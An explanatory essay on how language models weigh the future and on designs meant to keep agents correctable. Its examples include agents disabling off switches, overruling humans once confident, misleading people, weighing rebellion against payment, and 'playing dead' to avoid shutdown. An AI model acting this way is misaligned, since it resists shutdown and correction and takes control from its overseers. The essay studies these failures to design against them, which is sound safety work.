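It is hard to tell how much weight a language model gives to the future if its developers haven't deliberately made it short-sighted. Researchers have tried to find out by offering models a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later, as psychologists do with people.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers gave models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, money at that delay had a weight of one half. The weights for OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve, 1/(1 + kt), and fitted an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger.

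The shape of a discount curve doesn't establish the researchers' inference that large models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic curve with k = 1 per month gives money five years away a weight of 1.6%, while an exponential curve with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 55%. The researchers also excluded models whose answers were too inconsistent to produce a curve, so their main results describe only models that answered as if they had a stable time preference.

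Studies disagree about whether models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models with sums of up to $1,000 at delays of one month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 27 questions and found that models discounted less steeply. People in the comparison group had a discount rate, k, of about 0.013, while the models were below 0.005. If k is per day, as is usual for these questions, money 100 days away keeps 43% of its value for the people and at least 67% for the models.

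The two studies used different questions and delays, so both results may be correct. A model's measured patience can also change when the questions stay the same. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made a small model less patient and a larger one more patient.

Some models may have no consistent time preference to measure. Anyone who discounts the future consistently should be more willing to wait when the extra payment is larger, and less willing when the delay is longer. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering.

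*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) tested how much twelve models' time preferences changed when one sentence in the prompt told them to be future-oriented or present-oriented. The questions, about sums of around 20 cents a few weeks apart, could measure a shift in the discount factor of at most 0.33, from 0.62 to 0.95. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini came near that. Some models, including GPT-4o, shifted in the wrong direction.

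The two responsive models also became more patient when the prompt told them to be a finance minister, and less patient when it described a national disaster. Their answers seem to reflect the prompt at least as much as any lasting preference, so a developer can't measure a model's discount factor once and assume it applies in every use.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models can take a deadline into account. They offered $20,000 in six months or as much as $500,000 in ten years, and set a deadline one to five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared. Among 30 models, only leading commercial ones chose correctly at least 95% of the time. A model that fails this test may be patient but unable to reason about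 dates.

By adding a fixed pattern of numbers to Qwen3-4B's internal activity as it ran, researchers multiplied the odds that it would favour a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4. The reverse pattern made its writing focus on immediate problems, and stronger interventions in either direction made the writing worse. Developers might eventually use such a method to keep a model short-sighted, but this experiment measured only what one small model wrote, not how it would act over a long task.

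All of these studies use hypothetical money, which is a poor guide to the behaviour that matters for safety, namely whether a model would do worse at one task to gain more control over the next. A model that prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 in two years may only be reflecting that people can earn interest. A better test would give a model a series of real tasks and let it give up some success on an early one for wider permissions later.

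In another, slightly more relevant experiment in *Utility Engineering*, models compared outcomes that included futures in which their own preferences had reversed. The larger the model, the more it disliked reversals of its strongest preferences. A fully myopic system should be indifferent to what it will want later, so this is some evidence that the stated preferences of larger models aren't myopic. The paper notes that the result doesn't show models actively resisting such changes.

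### Why METR's time horizon is something else

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for leading models, which measures their ability to complete long tasks, not how far ahead they look. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a job that would take a skilled person ten hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

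The METR horizon doesn't measure γ. It measures what a model can complete, which depends on its skill, its planning depth and how well it recovers from mistakes. An agent trained with MONA might finish a ten-hour job if the approval signal was excellent at every step, even though its training gave no weight to anything after the current step. A perfectly patient agent that usually went wrong within ten minutes would have a METR horizon of less than ten minutes. A model that completes very long tasks might care only about finishing the current one.

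A system's METR time horizon and the weight it gives to distant outcomes may still rise together. If developers lengthen the METR horizon by rewarding finished projects, training credits actions for rewards that arrive more steps later, which could produce systems that give more weight to distant outcomes. A system that already gives weight to distant outcomes can also do more to bring them about once it can carry out longer plans.

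## How can an AI plan far ahead and leave other people's options open?

MONA relies on an overseer's foresight, so the agent can follow only plans that the overseer recognises as good. Other researchers let the agent plan far ahead itself but change its objective. They propose penalising it for closing off options, making it uncertain about its goal, making it cautious about taking risks to gain power, and rewarding it for how much power people have.

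### Charging the agent for lost options

Suppose a robot has to cross a room and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the robot's reward depends only on how quickly it arrives, it will knock the vase over. Designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would also have to think of everything else in the room that might break.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, propose a general penalty instead. At every step, the robot receives

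r − β × d

where r is its ordinary reward, β sets the weight of the penalty, and d measures how many options the robot has lost compared with some baseline state. Their measure, relative reachability, is

d = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0).

R(x, s) measures how easily the robot can get from x to s. If the quickest route takes N steps, R is γᵣᴺ, where γᵣ is the penalty's discount factor, separate from the one in the robot's reward. When γᵣ = 1, R is 1 for every state the robot can reach and 0 for every state it can't, so the penalty counts only irreversible changes.

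Suppose the room has 20 states, ten with the vase whole and ten with it broken. The robot can reach all 20 until it breaks the vase, and only ten afterwards, so at γᵣ = 1 breaking it gives d = 0.5. With β = 10, the penalty is 5, so the robot will walk around the vase if the shortcut gains it only 2. But it will still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50, because d is at most 1 and the penalty is therefore at most 10.

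Simpler penalties depend only on whether the robot can return to the baseline state, so they are the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for a hundred, but each breakage halves the number of arrangements the robot can still reach, so the first vase adds more to the penalty than the other 99 combined. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value most. That would help, but designers would need to know much of what people value, which the general penalty was supposed to save them from specifying.

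Discounting changes which options the penalty protects. A state 50 steps away has a weight of 0.61 at γᵣ = 0.99 but only 0.005 at γᵣ = 0.9, so a penalty with a low γᵣ hardly deters the robot from destroying options that take a long time to use. When γᵣ is below 1, the penalty also applies to reversible changes, such as moving a chair, because the robot would need time to put it back.

### Choosing a baseline

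The obvious baseline is the robot's starting state, but using it can make the robot interfere with other people. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so a robot that is penalized for every departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt.

The robot will leave the sushi alone if the baseline is what would have happened had it never acted. But this baseline creates a different problem when a vase is about to fall off the belt and the robot earns a reward for saving it. The robot saves the vase, collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the robot, so letting it break avoids further penalties for changing the outcome.

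A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized for a change only once, when it makes it, and gains nothing by undoing it later. Relative reachability performed close to the ideal in both simulations with this baseline, but scored 0 on the sushi task (where 1 is ideal) when the baseline was the starting state.

Even this baseline fails when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot driving a car along a winding road. If the robot did nothing, the car would crash, so the robot receives no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats.

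The larger problem is that relative reachability measures what the robot can reach. If an AI managing a fishery fences off the villagers' water, it can still take the fence down, so at γᵣ = 1 it receives no penalty. A good baseline stops the robot from taking away a customer's dinner, but the penalty still doesn't account for what people themselves can do.

### Charging for gains as well

Turner proposes a related method, attainable utility preservation. Designers give the agent some extra goals and penalize it whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains as well as losses, so an agent would be penalized for seizing a fishing ground if that made it better able to achieve those goals.

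Penalizing gains in ability also makes the agent easier to switch off. An agent that disables its off switch loses no abilities, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't deter it. When Krakovna and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty, using inaction as the baseline, agents penalized only for lost abilities disabled the switch, while agents penalized for changes in either direction left it alone. But an agent penalized for every gain has less reason to make changes people would welcome.

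The extra goals don't have to resemble what the designers want. In Turner's small grid worlds, five randomly generated goals were enough to make an agent careful. An agent that also simulated the next few steps passed all five of his tests, while relative reachability in its original form failed two. Turner reports that the method also works in more complex simulations based on Conway's Game of Life, without reducing performance on the intended task.

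Discounting can hide the effect of disabling an off switch. Suppose an agent will shut down in two steps unless it disables the switch, and its only extra goal is worth 1 for every step it stays on. With a discount factor of γ = 0.996, disabling the switch now makes that goal worth 250. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the goal is worth 249. The penalty is the difference between the two, which is only 1. Simulating several steps of inaction solves this, because the agent then compares disabling the switch with shutting down.

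A very low γ causes the opposite problem. The extra goals then depend mostly on the agent's immediate surroundings, so the agent receives a substantial penalty just for moving.

### Rewards for tasks that may come later

Designers can also reward an agent for staying able to do whatever people may ask of it later, as *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes. In an example from *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a robot has to clear a block out of a red region. A myopic planner puts the block in a nearby blue region, which the robot then has to clear for its next task. A planner that takes possible future tasks into account moves the block a little further, to a region where it won't be in the way.

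The robot's discount factor, γ, matters here much as it did in the marsh example. Suppose breaking the vase now gains the robot 0.5, and there is a 10% chance that someone will want the vase in n steps, which would be worth 10. Keeping the vase is then worth γⁿ, so the robot keeps it only if γⁿ is above 0.5. This means n can be at most 6 when γ = 0.9 and at most 68 when γ = 0.99.

This design protects the options of the people whose requests the designers anticipate. If the list of possible tasks includes only what the fishery's owners might ask for, the villagers get no protection. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* claims that its version gives the agent no incentive to interfere with other people's changes. The paper leaves to later work how to choose the tasks and how to handle environments with chance events.

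### Letting an informed human decide

The designs so far try to preserve options without finding out what people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the off-switch game, in which a robot's goal is to give a human what they want, but only the human knows what that is. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting at once yields 2, while letting an informed human decide yields 6, because the human will stop the action if it is harmful. As in the marsh, the difference of 4 is an option value, but here the human holds the option and the robot benefits from leaving it in place.

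If the human needs n steps to check, waiting is worth 6γⁿ, so the robot waits only if γⁿ is above one third. It will wait at most 10 steps when γ = 0.9, and not even one when γ = 0.3. A sufficiently impatient robot therefore has no reason to consult the human, even though it wants only to satisfy the human and knows that the human is better informed.

Acting early could be right if the human discounts the future as steeply as the system does. But a discount factor that engineers tuned to help the system learn may not reflect how much the human minds waiting.

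Patience alone won't keep the robot deferring to the human as it learns. If the robot thinks the action is good with probability p, acting is worth 20p − 10 and an immediate decision by an informed human is worth 10p. The robot will therefore wait n steps for the human's decision only while γⁿ is above 2 − 1/p.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Longest wait at γ = 0.9 | Longest wait at γ = 0.99 | Longest wait at γ = 0.999 |
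|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 steps | 109 steps | 1,098 steps |
| 90% | 1 step | 11 steps | 117 steps |
| 99% | none | 1 step | 10 steps |

The table is based on a human who never makes a mistake. If the human judges correctly with probability q, an immediate human decision is worth 10(p + q − 1), and the robot defers only if q is greater than p. So it will overrule someone who is right 95% of the time once it is 96% sure of its own view.

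That is reasonable only if the robot's confidence is justified. Turner cites work by Ryan Carey showing that the approach depends on the robot having a correct model of what people might want. If the model leaves out what they actually want, more evidence can make the robot confident in the wrong answer, and it will stop deferring when people most need to correct it.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a robot always stays under the supervision of a perfectly rational human. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only when it keeps track of its uncertainty about the human's preferences. A system that makes a single best guess about those preferences, as standard neural networks do, doesn't meet this condition.

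They also identify a problem with a common way of training language models, in which people must choose the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may choose differently on different days. A robot that learns from these choices will underestimate how rational the person is, which weakens its reason to defer to them.

### No preference about when to stop

A robot in the off-switch game accepts shutdown because it believes the human may know better. Thornley's proposed remedy for the shutdown problem doesn't depend on that belief. It gives up the requirement that an agent's preferences be complete. Under his proposal, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), an agent prefers one possible history to another only if both last equally long.

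Suppose the fishery manager doesn't discount, and its owners may shut it down after five seasons or after 20. Its best five-season plan earns 9 and its best 20-season plan earns 24. Under POST, it prefers 9 to any smaller five-season total and 24 to any smaller 20-season total, but it doesn't prefer 24 to 9. It therefore has no reason to give anything up to gain another 15 seasons. Patience affects only how it compares plans of the same length, so making it more patient no longer makes it willing to give up more to avoid shutdown.

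But in both of its best plans, the manager catches all the remaining fish in the final season. POST protects the owners' option to shut the manager down, but it does not protect the fish or the villagers who depend on them.

Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way. The agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button that made the game longer. The training reward, called DReST, shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length of game, so the agent learns to vary it. (The "D" stands for "discounted", but the discount is for repetition, not delay.) The researchers measured how evenly each agent spread its choices over the possible lengths, and what share of the maximum possible coins it collected for the length it chose. The agents came close to the best possible score on both.

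If pressing the button requires no sacrifice and there are two possible episode lengths, a perfectly neutral agent will still press it half the time. The hope is that an agent with no preference between the lengths won't make a sacrifice to extend its life, and resisting shutdown usually requires one. The grid-world experiments don't show whether a capable system would stay indifferent once developers also trained it on long, profitable projects.

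Benavoli and colleagues propose giving a shutdown instruction strict priority, so that no amount of success at a task can outweigh it. This works at any γ, unlike a finite penalty for disobedience. Taken literally, however, it would let a one-in-a-billion chance of disobeying a shutdown instruction outweigh everything else the agent was doing. They also acknowledge that an agent would find it hard to learn from people's choices that shutdown is desirable only when someone asks for it.

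### Preferring a small salary to a large gamble

An agent that tries to seize power usually risks failure, so its developers might deter it by making it cautious. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, recommends training AI systems to value each extra dollar less than the last. It suggests the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

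where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future income, and α sets how cautious it is. At α = 0.01, $100 has a utility of 0.63 and $394 has a utility of 0.98. Owning the universe has a utility of 1.

Suppose this AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and that its developers have a 51% chance of keeping a promise to pay it if it cooperates. Rebelling is worth 0.5. A promised payment of x is worth 0.51(1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. An AI that had the same doubts but didn't mind risk would have to be promised 98% of the universe to cooperate.

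Unlike in the shutdown calculations, no future here is worth more than 1, so extra patience can't keep raising the value of a takeover. Patience also lowers the wage the AI needs. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day has a present value of $394. At 1% a year, one cent a day is enough to reach the same present value, while an AI that halved the value of income with each year of delay would need 75 cents a day. At a 10% rate, a single payment after five years would have to be $633 to match it.

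Paying an AI not to rebel fails if the AI thinks it is more likely to win than to be paid. If it thinks a rebellion has a 99% chance of success and a promise of payment has a 98% chance of being kept, no payment is large enough. Forethought expects weaker systems to come first, and suggests paying them to reveal whether their goals differ from ours and to help make later systems safe.

Too much caution also causes problems. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when its risk aversion, α, is 0.01, but steals when α is above about 0.07. Forethought also warns that a risk-averse AI might refuse instructions that slightly raise the chance of something it considers catastrophic.

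Risk aversion also doesn't prevent harm that carries no risk for the AI. An impatient fishery manager catches all the fish because it is certain to get them, so making it more risk-averse doesn't protect the fish or the village.

Researchers have started to test this approach on language models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to make models with 9 billion to 31 billion parameters risk-averse by shaping their general character. The trained models were also risk-averse in situations unlike those in training. The amount of training text had by far the largest effect. The paper leaves open whether the resulting preferences are consistent enough for developers to buy a model's cooperation.

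Leading models are already somewhat risk-averse without such training. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured how much of a gamble's average value models would give up for certainty. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million, while Claude Sonnet 5's share rose from 10% to 24%. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

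These figures are far below what Forethought has in mind. Even the AI in its much less cautious example, with α = 0.000001, would need an offer of about $3.94 million rather than $394. If that AI faced an even chance of $10 million or nothing, it would give up 86% of the average value to get a certain amount instead.

The results also show that a model's behaviour with small sums is a poor guide to its behaviour with large ones. Developers can't offer a model a real chance to take over the world, so they have to extrapolate from lower stakes. Forethought suggests training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000. It reports that in early experiments, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, but imperfectly, to astronomically high ones.

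### Making human power the goal

A well-paid AI leaves people alone because of what it gets in return. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a robot whose only goal is to protect and increase people's power. It doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants. For every goal a person might have, it estimates the probability V that they would achieve it if they tried, and then adds up the squares:

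X = sum over possible goals of V².

The person's power is log₂X, measured in bits. Someone who can choose reliably among four outcomes has X = 4, or two bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable choices. If someone can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, X is 1, compared with 2 for a choice between two certain outcomes.

The robot's reward at each step is roughly minus the sum of 1/X over all the people it counts. (The full formula includes a small adjustment that discourages trading power at one time for power at another.) Suppose two villagers can each choose between fishing and farming. X is 2 for each of them, so the robot's reward is −1. If it gives the whole fishing ground to one villager, X falls to 1 for the other, which contributes −1 by itself. The favoured villager's contribution is always negative, however powerful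 they become, so the total is now below −1. The robot therefore can't make up for taking away someone's last choice by giving more to someone else.

In a later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a similar objective from explicit principles, such as aversion to inequality. They measure a person's ability to achieve a goal as a discounted probability, which they then square. A goal that someone is sure to achieve in 50 steps therefore has a weight of 0.37 if the discount factor for human goals is 0.99, but only 0.00003 if it is 0.9. Designers who set this factor too low would build a robot that hardly protects people's long-term projects, even if the robot's own discount factor is high.

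The robot's own discount factor, γ, determines how much it values people's power at later times. Suppose a dangerous tool would raise someone's X from 2 to 4 for one step, but with a 10% chance of an accident that leaves X at 1 permanently. Under the simplified reward, handing over the tool gains the robot 0.25 now and loses it an average of 0.05 at every later step, so the robot hands it over only if γ is below 0.83. A patient robot may therefore restrict what people can do now to protect what they can do later, which they might not want.

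Patience also makes the robot ask for confirmation more often, because people sometimes make mistakes and an irreversible act ends their chance to change their minds. In one simple model, people give the wrong command 10% of the time and the discount factor for their goals is 0.99. The robot asks twice before obeying, even if it gives no weight to later steps.

The 2025 paper tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a human from part of the grid. Both discount factors were 0.99. The robot had no information about where the human wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The 2026 paper leaves further tests to a companion paper.

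Heitzig and Potham also list behaviour that designers might not want. If the robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it, it will generally disable the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. If it thinks it helps people enough, it may disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about how others are likely to behave, if the false beliefs would help them achieve more. In each case, the robot would be trying to increase human power as it estimates it, and people would find it harder to correct that estimate if it was wrong.

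### What each design needs to get right

| Design | Whose options it protects | What its designers must get right | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties and future-task rewards | The agent's, and other people's indirectly | The baseline, and which states, goals or tasks count | Grid worlds and simulations based on the Game of Life |
| Uncertainty about the goal | Those of the human who gives the instructions | The range of things that human might want | Mostly mathematical models |
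| No preference about length | Those of whoever can shut the agent down | Indifference that survives further training | Grid worlds, with nearly the best possible scores |
| Risk aversion | Those of people a rebellion would harm | Caution at stakes no one can test, and trust in payment | Language models choosing between gambles |
| Human power as the goal | Those of everyone the robot counts | The model of how people behave, and who counts | One grid world, with success in five of five runs |

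Developers could combine some of these designs. For example, they could also penalise a risk-averse agent for lost options, which would cover harm that carries no risk for the agent. But they would still need to know whether good behaviour in tests will continue elsewhere.

Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, study this question for agents that accept shutdown. Suppose every nearly optimal policy in one environment shuts down within some average number of steps. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies even closer to optimal will take, on average, less than one extra step to shut down, as long as they don't "play dead".

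An agent plays dead if it enters a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave. Adding such a state can be an arbitrarily small change to the environment, yet it may produce an agent that never shuts down. Developers who tested the agent only in the original environment would have no warning, because that environment had no such state.
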